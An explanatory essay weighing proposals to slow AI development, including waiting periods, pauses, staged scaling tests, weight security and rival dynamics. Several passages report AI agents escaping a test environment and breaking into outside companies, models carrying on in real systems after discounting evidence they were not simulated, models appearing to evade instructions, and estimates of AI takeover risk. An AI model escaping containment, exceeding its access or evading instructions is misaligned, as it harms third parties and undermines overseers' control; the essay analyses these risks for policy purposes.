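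The waiting period is the part of Amodei's plan aimed most directly at the speed of growth. He recommends 60 to 90 days, though Anthropic has so far adopted only 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The wait is meant to interrupt the feedback loop behind a software intelligence explosion by keeping a new model from immediately speeding up work on its successor.

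A waiting period for new AI models would probably gain much less time than Amodei wants. Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the idea in the AI Futures Project's model of takeoff in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is nearly as good. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every 3.6 months, an AI model 60 days behind can still do tasks about two-thirds as long as the newest one can.

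Extending Gould and Bostock's two results in a straight line suggests that a 90-day wait would gain about six months, and a wait of about six months would gain a full year. Four to six months is long enough to repair a lot of software or finish a small trial like the one for acne treatments, but too short for most laws. The limits on capability could gain more time, because a company would have to wait until its safety work caught up, however long that took. They would also tie the pace of AI directly to the pace of the response, at least for safety and security.

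Someone would have to decide when safety had caught up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to leaving such decisions to the industry. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Amodei's company is winning that competition. Licensed outsiders could do the testing under the proposed law. They would need enough access to unreleased models to judge them, and enough staff to finish testing each model before the next was ready.

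## The case that slowing down fails or costs too much

Many people who oppose a slowdown accept that laws, schools and safety research need time. But they doubt that a pause would provide useful time, or think its drawbacks would outweigh the value of the extra time.

### Progress that builds up during a pause

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists fourteen ways a pause could backfire. In one, companies stop training large models while chip production and algorithm research continue. When the pause ends, developers have a hardware overhang like the one Shulman and Sandberg described, and a stock of untried ideas. AI then improves explosively, and people have had no practice living with slightly weaker systems.

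Suppose the largest training runs use 10²⁶ FLOP, and governments forbid all runs above 10²⁴ FLOP for two years. As in earlier examples, training compute had been growing fourfold a year and methods had been getting three times as efficient, so effective compute grew 12-fold a year. If the stock of AI chips keeps growing as fast as training runs used to, companies have 16 times as much computing power after two years, and their methods are nine times as efficient. The first full-size run then has 144 times the effective compute of the last one before the ban. That is two years of progress at once. The jump is smaller if the ban also covers chips or research:

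| During the ban | Computing power | Methods | Jump at the end | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip stock and research grow as before | 16× | 9× | 144× | 2.0 |
| Factories keep making chips but don't expand, research continues | 3.8× | 9× | 34× | 1.4 |
| Chip production stops, research continues | 1× | 9× | 9× | 0.9 |
| Chip stock grows as before, research stops | 16× | 1× | 16× | 1.1 |
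| Both stop | 1× | 1× | none | 0 |

Even in the first row, AI is no more capable after the ban than it would have been without one. Companies would have made the same 144-fold gain by then through a series of models. The ban removes those intermediate models, along with the small accidents that people could have learned from. This loss is serious if people adapt mostly by trial and error, but matters less if they mostly need time to finish work they have already started, such as a law or security repairs.

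Governments could also end the ban gradually. If they let effective compute rise about 3.5-fold every six months, progress would resume at its old pace without a jump. But the surplus chips would still exist, so a company or country that broke the limit could make the whole jump in one training run. Governments would have to enforce the limit for as long as the surplus lasted.

The growth rates in the example are probably too high for a real ban. Researchers who can't do large experiments would find fewer of the methods that work only at scale, and investors might leave. The pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, opposes a pause for the second reason. wolajacy thinks recent progress depends on a wave of investment that would be hard to restart, so a pause would probably bring an "AI winter", a long period of low funding. Only the falling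 price of computing power would then drive progress. At the earlier figure of 1.5-fold a year, a fixed budget would buy 2.25 times as much computing power after two years, not 16 times. The objection that a pause would drive investors away conflicts with the objection that chips would pile up during it, because few chips can pile up if investors have stopped paying for them.

A long ban that doesn't restrict research gets harder to enforce every year, because the cost of matching a given model keeps falling. In Bostrom's extreme case, the pause lasts until people can run a dangerous model on ordinary consumer hardware.

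### Whether slow adoption already gives people time

If AI's effects arrive slowly anyway, slowing the development of models gives up benefits and gains little. The best-known basis for this objection is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed economies but were still ordinary tools. They distinguish between new methods, the products that use them, and the slow adoption of those products. According to a critical summary, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they also consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent.

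Radiology fits their view well. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them. Nine years later, the Mayo Clinic was using more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and had 55% more radiologists than in 2016, according to Prospect magazine.

But slow adoption doesn't always mean slow change. If hospitals always use models that are five years old, the models they use still improve as fast as the newest ones did five years earlier. A fixed delay lets people see what is coming, which helps if somebody studies the newest models and prepares. Change slows only if organisations can absorb a limited amount of it each year.

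Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI's effects will be easy to foresee. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they point out that AI companions and the harm done by flattering chatbots surprised most observers, while the election manipulation many people predicted had not happened. People could start using chatbots at once, so slow adoption gave little protection against these surprises.

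In a 2026 note on automated research, Narayanan adds that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. He thinks AI could make this worse, because researchers who use the same few models tend towards the same ideas. METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before is some evidence against this, at least for AI research at one company.

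A sufficiently capable AI system might not have to wait for people to adopt it. The agents that escaped OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 broke into companies that had not chosen to let them in. AI companies can also use their own models as soon as the models work. Patel expects that automating AI research could compress all the progress between GPT-3 and GPT-6 into one year, and that the resulting system would be as generally capable as a person. An office might adopt such a system about as easily as it hires a new employee.

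*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers when AI reaches a capability, when it affects the physical world, and when it reaches a point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome in practice. Slow adoption delays the physical effects, but it delays the point of no return only if AI needs people's cooperation to get there.

Narayanan partly accepts this. He thinks people can stay in control as long as they oversee the work at enough points, but could lose control if AI improves AI in a closed loop without them. He considers such a loop a better target for regulation than training compute. So someone can think a general slowdown is pointless and still want to slow this one process.

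### The cost in lives

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths, tens of millions more people would die for each year it was delayed. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery, because the patient is also in danger without the operation.

In his simplest model, the average person has 40 more years to live without superintelligence. If superintelligence arrives safely and cures ageing, everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and lives about 1,400 more years on average. Launching it at once then increases life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. This limit is very sensitive to the assumptions. If AI added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%. For someone who values each future year 3% less than the one before, it would be 44%, even with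 the full 1,400 years.

Bostrom then asks how long to wait. He assumes that safety research reduces the risk by a steady percentage each year, and finds that the best delay in years is

**(1 ÷ *r*) × ln(*p* × (*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁))**

Here *p* is the risk of launching today, *m*₀ is the present yearly death rate (1/40), *m*₁ is the later one (1/1,400), and *r* is −ln(1 − *g*), where *g* is the yearly fall in risk. The formula gives these delays:

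| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting achieves little if safety research is very slow, and a short wait is enough if the research is very fast. If the risk falls by a tenth of its current level each year, the best time to launch is when it has reached about 19%. At that level, waiting another year would reduce the risk by about 2 percentage points, but about 2% of people would die before the launch and gain nothing from the lower risk.

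However, the model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Its constant 2.5% annual death rate gives the right average remaining lifespan of 40 years, but it makes a 20-year-old as likely to die next year as an 80-year-old. About 170,000 people actually die each day, or about 0.8% of the world's eight billion people each year. With that death rate, waiting is worthwhile until the risk has fallen to about 6%. Someone facing a 20% risk that falls 10% a year should then wait several years instead of eight months.

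In a more detailed version, safety research goes fastest just after AGI first exists, because researchers can then study the real system and get its help. Bostrom often finds that the best plan is to reach that stage quickly and then pause for a few months to a few years, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Safety tests could lengthen or shorten the pause. Like Amodei, he thinks delay is more useful late in AI development than early.

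In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, although extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. In the preface to an online version, he stresses that an overall verdict would have to consider other important factors. He also thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for safer AI if people became confident that ordinary medicine would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years.

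By his reasoning, old and ill people should generally want superintelligence sooner than young and healthy ones. But Olle Häggström, a 58-year-old mathematician who worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, finds the case for speeding up abhorrent in present circumstances.

### Whether faster growth makes people safer

Slower growth could also leave people in danger for longer. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) begins with risks that depend on the technology a society already has. Suppose people can engineer deadly germs but can't yet protect themselves, and this carries a 1% risk of ending civilisation each year. The chance of surviving until better defences are developed is 61% if that takes 50 years and 78% if it takes 25.

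Growth also makes people richer, and richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety. The yearly risk may therefore rise at first and later fall. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, a ten-year leap in technology raises the chance of long-term survival from 65% to about 65.7%.

Developing a technology can also be dangerous in itself, like a round of Russian roulette. If each step carries the same risk however quickly the steps come, speed makes no difference. In their model, before any policy response, the total risk from a given stretch of progress is proportional to

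**speed^(ζ − 1)**

where ζ (zeta) measures how steeply the yearly risk rises with speed. Doubling the speed halves the total risk if ζ is 0, leaves it unchanged if ζ is 1, and doubles it if ζ is 2. People who want slower AI so that society can adapt are in effect saying that ζ is above 1, because each system teaches them less if the next one arrives too soon.

In a newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) find that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may easily be high. According to a passage reprinted in *Strategy* (2026), this rate can also have an upper limit if haste makes development more dangerous.

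Suppose that a stretch of AI progress at today's speed carries a 4% risk from haste (with ζ = 2) and a 1% risk from other dangers during that time. At half the speed, each risk is 2%, so the total falls from 5% to 4%. At a quarter of the speed, the total is back at 5%. If the risk from haste were instead 1% and the risk from other dangers 4%, the safest speed would be twice today's. Nobody has measured either risk for AI.

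In Bostrom's model, AI becomes safer every year that people hold off launching it, but in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic model, a society that stops progressing faces the same yearly risk forever, so a catastrophe eventually becomes certain. Their paper also gives an example in which safety improves with time regardless of technology. In that case, faster growth can make catastrophe certain when society might otherwise have survived.

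A slowdown of AI alone is closer to Bostrom's assumption, since medicine and safety research could continue. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result is about speeding up all technology together. They note that encouraging vaccines while discouraging germ engineering may work better than changing the pace of all research. A comment in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* similarly suggests putting more resources into safety without changing growth, and doubts that the case for speed holds if AI makes peak risk very high.

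### Time that nobody uses

Ege Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. Patel subtitled Erdil's discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." A government that doesn't know what it is preparing for could easily waste a two-year pause. Bostrom says that people who have seen a pointless pause will be less willing to pause again when it would help.

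But if everyone waits until the danger is obvious, it may be too late to respond. Erdil thinks very rapid progress is much less likely than Kokotajlo does, but Patel reports that both think even Erdil's odds call for a serious plan. Mowshowitz wants a plan that works whether or not superintelligence arrives in 2027. Governments could plan for both cases by starting now to prepare the means for a pause and by agreeing on what would trigger it, such as AI taking over most of a company's research.

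Bostrom also worries that a temporary pause could become permanent, because the people in charge might always prefer to wait a little longer. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks this is unlikely. She compares the worry to that of someone on fire who doesn't want the flames put out, for fear of never getting warm again. She argues that people won't forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters think, and that too much regulation would do far less harm than too little.

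### Rivals who don't stop

Amodei rejects a pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Suppose the leading company's AI has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, its rival's has a 20% chance, and the rival has a 10% chance of finishing first. The overall risk is 11%. By slowing down, the leader can halve its own risk to 5%, but it becomes more likely to lose the race. The slowdown still reduces the overall risk if the rival's chance of winning stays below 40%. If the rival's AI had a 50% chance of causing a disaster, the limit would be 20%. So the objection is strongest when the rival is close behind and much less careful. (These sums leave out theft of the leader's model and any harm the rival might do with a safe one.)

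In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replies that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years. The American lead is much shorter than that, so a slowdown in one country wouldn't be enough. Erdil and Kokotajlo agree that the United States should stop antagonising China if safety will require a treaty.

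A single company could also make its pause conditional. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that the company stop training frontier models, move its researchers to safety and products, and resume training if others don't follow. A company that is four months ahead could try this for three months and still be a month ahead. Irving admits that the evidence about whether others were following would be ambiguous, and that companies rarely act on ambiguous evidence.

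Irving was answering the blogger Scott Alexander, who opposes campaigns asking companies to stop unilaterally and raise awareness. Alexander still supports a global pause, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026).

Bostrom also finds it relatively attractive for the leading project to use up its lead by spending the time on safety. This slowdown would need no new enforcement agency and would end automatically when a rival caught up. But he puts current leads at a few months at most. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, they might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle. A longer international ban would give each side more reason to cheat, and stricter enforcement would make the ban more likely to become permanent.

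### Which slowdowns the objections count against

If AI is going to save lives, any delay means some of those lives are lost, however well governments design it. A month's delay could mean about five million deaths that AI might have prevented. This rules out slowing down only if the risk from AI is already low or waiting does little to reduce it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI's effects will keep arriving slowly, their objection also applies to any general slowdown, but not to a limit on AI research that runs without people.

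The other objections depend on how the pause is designed. Stored-up progress is a problem if a ban does not restrict chips or research and then ends all at once. Time is most likely to go unused if the pause comes early and there is no plan for using it. Rivals gain most if one country pauses alone for a long time.

Solving one of these problems can make another worse. To prevent a jump at the end, governments would have to control chip factories and perhaps research, which requires much stronger enforcement than a ban on large training runs. Waiting until people understand the stakes leaves less time to negotiate with China.

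A pause of a few months, just as AI becomes able to take over AI research, would avoid most of these difficulties if rivals joined in or the leader was far enough ahead to pause alone. Safety researchers could do a lot in that time, but most legislation and worker retraining would take longer. Gaining years of extra time would mean accepting more of the risks of a long pause.

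## Why the first holder of a much stronger system might treat it like dynamite

A jump in capability could itself give a company enough of a lead to pause without being overtaken. If the company finds a training method with a compute-equivalent gain of 30, rivals who don't know the method need about two and a half years to catch up by buying chips. Until then, nobody else has such a system, and the company's managers decide how to use it. One proposal is that they should handle it like dynamite, using a little at a time, keeping the rest locked up, and letting only trained people near it.

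### Why a jump calls for extra caution

A company that releases a slightly better model every few months already knows a lot about each one, because millions of people have used the previous version. If the old model caused no disasters in a billion conversations, the company can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below three per billion. That is a sensible first guess for a slightly better model, but it is little evidence about a far more capable one, since the old model may have been harmless only because it was too weak to do much damage.

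A completely new kind of AI might have no earlier version for people to learn from. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects that brain-like AI will be able to take over before anyone has put it to work, even inside the company that develops it.

Tests written for weaker models may also be too easy, as Anthropic found with Mythos Preview. And a test of one copy can miss what many copies do together. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents, running an unreleased model, had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. Patel (2026) calculates in *Noam Brown* that a person would need about 4,000 years of full-time work to do as much thinking as the agents did. Brown, an OpenAI researcher who works on such systems, told Patel there isn't yet good science on how agents perform together at that scale.

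Companies already have trouble measuring what their newest models can do. In August, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" hacking abilities, the most dangerous rating in its safety framework. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had dismantled the team responsible for such ratings, according to *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), a post for the campaign group ControlAI.

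Testing is worth much more when mistakes are permanent. Suppose a month of testing would catch half of all serious faults, but the company would lose a month of the system's benefits by waiting. If fixing a fault meant losing five months of benefits, testing would be worthwhile only when the chance of a fault was above 40%. If the fault were permanent and the loss equal to 1,000 months of benefits, testing would be worthwhile at any chance above 0.2%.

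Christiano's estimate of the danger is far above that. He told Patel in November that the risk of AI taking over within a year looked more like 10% than 1%, and significantly higher than 10% if companies took no precautions that slowed them much. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes his view as a 50% chance of disaster if developers go as fast as they can. Even someone who thinks these figures are ten times too high should want the month of testing.

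Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, argues that safe development depends on better safety methods, the ability to judge risk, and the ability to hold back. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes for himself.) A jump makes existing safety methods and risk estimates less reliable at the same time, so the company that built the system must rely more on holding back. If no competitor has a similar model, none will find a fault first and warn everyone else.

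### How far the comparison holds

Blasting crews start with small charges when they don't know the rock. They keep detonators apart from explosives, store both in locked buildings away from houses, and need a licence. An AI company could train small versions first, keep a new system off the internet, guard its weights and limit who can use it.

Dynamite is dangerous even when it works perfectly. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger from superintelligence is the power it gives people, along with easier access to dangerous technologies, rather than loss of human control. If he is right, even a system that obeys every order needs to be guarded, because the next person to give it orders may want something terrible.

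Alfred Nobel invented dynamite to make nitroglycerine safer to handle. Nitroglycerine is a liquid that can explode when someone knocks or drops it, and an explosion at Nobel's factory killed his younger brother in 1864. Three years later, Nobel patented dynamite, which is nitroglycerine soaked into a porous material that makes it much more stable. A company that has just made a jump in AI capability is more like someone with the first bottle of nitroglycerine, because nobody has yet found a safe form of the new system.

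The comparison is also too reassuring in other ways. A manufacturer knows how much energy a stick of dynamite will release, while a new AI system's abilities depend partly on how many copies run, for how long and with what tools. Unlike someone who steals dynamite, a thief who copies a model's weights can run as many copies as the available chips allow. The theft can also be harder to notice, because the owner still has the original file, whereas missing sticks can be counted.

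Unlike dynamite, AI agents can also act on their own. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into outside companies while looking for a way out of a test. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that cases in which models appeared to evade human instructions have increased the pressure on the industry to slow down.

Anthropic also had problems with containment. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), it described four cases in which Claude models got into real outside systems during security tests. Staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup error had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and carried on with their tasks. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these cases. In August, CNN had reported in *An AI model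 from Meta also hacked another company during testing* that the problem went beyond OpenAI and Anthropic.

These incidents are better evidence about human error than about AI cunning. If one test in 1,000 has a faulty barrier, a company that runs 1,000 tests has a 63% chance of at least one failure. A second, independent barrier that fails just as rarely would cut the chance of both failing in the same test to about 0.1%. The two barriers could be, for instance, a software restriction and a room with no outside connection. Telling a model that nothing around it is real isn't a barrier, and could make the damage worse if the model acts on that claim.

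### Increasing the power in steps

Under its first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2023, Anthropic planned to test its models at least once for every fourfold increase in effective compute. It also promised to pause scaling whenever its safety procedures fell behind, and it defined scaling to include both better algorithms and more computing power. A sudden algorithmic gain would therefore have called for new tests even if the company had added no computing power.

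Suppose that a new method has a gain of 1,000 at every scale, and the company's largest runs use 10²⁶ FLOP and take 100 days. A run of 10²³ FLOP with the new method should match the company's best existing model. From there, fourfold steps lead up to the full-size run:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Effective compute, compared with the best old model | Days on the company's cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 1× | 0.1 |
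| 4 × 10²³ | 4× | 0.4 |
| 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 16× | 1.6 |
| 6.4 × 10²⁴ | 64× | 6 |
| 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 256× | 25 |
| 10²⁶ | about 1,000× | 100 |

The five smaller runs take 33 days in total. If testers spend two weeks on each, the company starts its full-size run about three and a half months later than it could have, a modest delay for five chances to notice a problem. The tests need a fixed length because the first three runs take only about two days of computing. An impatient company could have a model with 16 times the effective compute of its old one before testers had finished with the first of the new models.

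If the method's gain grows with scale, the company should increase training compute in smaller steps. When the gain rises as compute to the power 0.4, as in an earlier example, four times the training compute gives about seven times the effective compute. To limit each step to a fourfold increase in effective compute, the company should increase training compute only 2.7 times. It can estimate the right increase from the smaller runs, though the estimate may be poor at first.

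The company should also write down the score it expects before each run and stop if the result is much better. If ordinary results exceed the stopping threshold 5% of the time, about 23% of five-run sequences will have at least one false alarm. Stopping therefore has to mean pausing until someone explains the surprise, rather than abandoning the method. This is harder than it sounds, because everyone at the company has been hoping for an unexpectedly good score.

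Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026 to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026). The version that took effect in July relies on a roadmap of planned safety work, Risk Reports about the dangers of the company's models, and outside review of those reports (Anthropic, 2026). According to Anthropic, since April its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request these reviews and has had to approve the reviewers.

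In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, researchers at GovAI welcomed the rewrite's extra transparency, but noted that the reports still depend largely on what the company says about itself. They worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, they preferred honesty about a company's limits to promises it wouldn't keep.

A careful report can examine dangers that a simple threshold would miss. But the older kind of rule works better for a jump, because the size of the gain determines when testing starts. A company could go through all six rows of the table between two annual reports. It could easily combine the two approaches by reporting at regular intervals and again after each fourfold step.

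### Who should use it first

After six weeks of internal use, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations that build or protect widely used software, including Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, through Project Glasswing. This let them look for flaws in their own software before the public, and therefore criminals, had an equally good tool.

Such a head start lasts only until a public model catches up. Mythos Preview was about four months of progress ahead of GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's security tests. That is enough time to repair a lot of software, but not to replace old equipment that nobody maintains.

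After a bigger jump, the first users might be a handful of testers who can't connect the system to anything. The company could then allow tasks whose results people can check, such as finding flaws in its own software, and give a wider group access only after weeks without trouble. By late 2026, Anthropic had paused general release of its new frontier models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

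A system can cause harm even if the company only uses it internally. The most tempting internal use is AI research, where a faulty model could affect every later one. Anthropic's 14-day wait directly addresses this risk and applies to every new model that "advances the frontier" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei calls the wait an experiment and a small first step, and The Straits Times reports that it could get longer.

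Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimate that if Anthropic kept up such a wait throughout takeoff, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all office work by about four weeks. With the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for a law, they estimate that the first delay would be about two months and the second about three and a half to five months. The second delay is longer because more generations of models are held back before that milestone.

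A two-week wait leaves very little time to find a subtle fault in a system that might be able to hide it. The wait is more useful as practice for a longer one, because staff learn which work depends on the newest model and how to switch that model off for that work.

Outside testers can help in that time if they have enough access. According to Amodei, Anthropic has already begun working with outside evaluators inside the company, as his proposed law would require. Such evaluators would be especially useful after a jump, when hardly anyone else knows the system exists. But they also need permission to publish what they find, and METR mostly lacked that permission for its key evidence about Anthropic.

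### Stolen weights and stolen ideas

A thief doesn't have to follow any of these rules. Christiano therefore thinks AI companies should pause further algorithmic progress until they can protect their models' weights and their research secrets. (He recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself.)

He argued to Patel that an intelligence explosion may well reach a point where developers can no longer control their AI systems. They would then want to slow down, but if China, say, had already stolen the system or the techniques behind it, a company that stopped would only hand the lead to whoever had the copy. Developers might watch their own models going wrong and feel unable to stop. He therefore thinks security should improve before anyone builds a system that powerful.

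The longer a company pauses, the more likely theft is to undermine the pause. If spies have a 2% chance of success each month, their chance of succeeding is about 3% over six weeks, 22% over a year and 38% over two years. Cutting the monthly chance to 0.2% lowers the two-year figure to about 5%. Good security therefore gives a company the option of a long pause.

The size of a large model's weights makes them easier to guard than an idea. The weights might take up a terabyte. If the company limits outgoing data to one megabyte a second, a thief needs more than eleven days to get the whole file out, and guards may notice. But the idea behind a new training method might fit on one page or in an employee's memory.

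Yet the idea could be more useful than the weights to a rival with plenty of chips, because it would improve every model the rival trains afterwards, while stolen weights provide a single model that soon becomes outdated. If the method makes training compute 30 times as effective, a rival with only a tenth of the leader's training compute could build a model with three times the effective compute of the leader's previous one.

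Pausing only algorithmic progress would leave companies free to train larger models with existing methods. At the earlier growth rates, each year of the pause would still bring 56% of a year's progress in effective compute at the old pace. Unused chips would not pile up during the pause. People could keep adapting to steadily better models, while the feedback loop behind a software intelligence explosion would mostly stop.

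Christiano's pause would be hard to enforce. Inspectors can see whether a giant data centre is running, but a small experiment takes minutes and looks much like other work. Nobody has settled how much security is enough, either. Security that keeps out criminals might take months to build, and security that keeps out a determined major government could take years. The pause is therefore most practical if companies impose it on themselves, with evaluators inside who can see what researchers are doing.

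Anthropic has taken a much smaller step in the same direction. It postponed pre-training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour fits human intentions). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reprints a passage in which Amodei calls the delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He says no security incident prompted it. According to Lotz, Anthropic will wait longer if necessary.

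The delay postpones dangerous abilities by far less. The AI Futures Project's model gives a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks that is slightly too low. Research continues while the training run is delayed, so the run will start with better methods. If methods improve threefold a year, six weeks of work makes them about 13% more efficient, which by itself recovers nearly three weeks of ordinary progress. Anthropic's existing models also keep helping with research, and the delayed model is only one of many steps towards dangerous abilities.

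Some readers doubted that the delay slowed Anthropic down. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished one round of pre-training and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that Anthropic was also moving researchers from capabilities to safety work, and a third thought that an insider would expose a fake pause. Outsiders can't settle this from an announcement. Even so, the delay may be worthwhile, because its main purpose was better security, and two or three days is a poor measure of that. A fair test is whether the weights are much harder to steal in January than in November.

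### Whether caution gives one company too much power

Restricted access leaves a few people with something everyone else lacks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists new ways to concentrate power as one of the major challenges of rapid AI progress. A company that withheld a vastly better system for everyone's safety could sound responsible while becoming very powerful.

The danger comes from a company that locks others out and keeps using the system itself. Someone who stores dynamite safely also limits their own use of it, and a company that applies the same principle must restrict its own use at least as strictly as anyone else's. Anthropic's waiting period does this in a small way, because it applies to the job from which the company has most to gain. Other rules could require that several people approve any large task, that outside evaluators can read a record of every task,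 and that exclusive access ends on a set date unless an outside body extends it.

That outside body would have considerable power too. Amodei wants any government decision to block a model to follow a well-defined process, so that it isn't secretive or arbitrary. Lifland and his colleagues doubt that anyone can avoid disputed judgements, because people can't yet measure the risks well. They still prefer a government veto to trusting companies to weigh their own profits against the public's safety. People who distrust both companies and governments might accept a veto if courts and legislators could overrule it.

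### If rivals don't wait

A real jump gives the first holder more time to be careful than an ordinary leader has. The three and a half months of step-by-step testing would use up about an eighth of a lead of two and a half years. Without a jump, the lead is much shorter. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, so Anthropic's six-week delay equals an eighth to a quarter of it.

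The first holder could lose its lead quickly if the method got out. DeepSeek caught up with OpenAI's first reasoning models so fast partly because their release showed that the approach worked. A cautious company therefore also has a selfish reason to delay a launch, since a launch would show rivals what to look for. Some rivals might find out through spies anyway, and a hostile government that learned of the system might try to sabotage it.

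A company can also design a pause around its own work. Irving points out that it can choose which teams and training runs to stop, which is much easier than agreeing with competitors on one definition of a pause. It can then tighten the definition if others join. Governments have made a modest start internationally. According to Amodei, the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

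Mowshowitz objects that the leader's caution may be part of the problem. Anthropic wants to stay in front so that its safety practices influence the rest of the industry, and he thinks this also encourages everyone else to race. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, and that a company can influence others to some extent without leading. That weakens the case for a careful company to rush towards a jump, but it isn't a reason for a company that has already made one to be less careful.

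### If no jump comes

Much of the burden of this preparation depends on how fast capability grows, so it would be lighter if progress were gradual, as people who might call it a waste expect. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, a fourfold step takes nearly seven months, so a company would stop for tests about twice a year, which is roughly how often it would want to test a new model anyway. At twice that pace, the steps would come every three and a half months, and at four times the pace, every seven weeks. If each round of tests took two weeks, the share of time spent testing would rise from about 7% at the slowest of these paces to 28% at the fastest.

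A rule of this kind is most burdensome when growth is fastest, and a sudden thousandfold gain would require five rounds of tests at once. Better security for model weights costs money whether or not a jump comes, but it also protects ordinary models, which are valuable enough to steal.

The extreme measures are harder to justify when capability grows steadily. If a slightly weaker system has been in public use for months without serious harm, withholding its successor for a year would mostly deprive people of something useful. A company should decide in advance what would count as a jump, such as a gain of more than 16-fold in effective compute or a score far above its forecast, and reserve the strictest rules for jumps.
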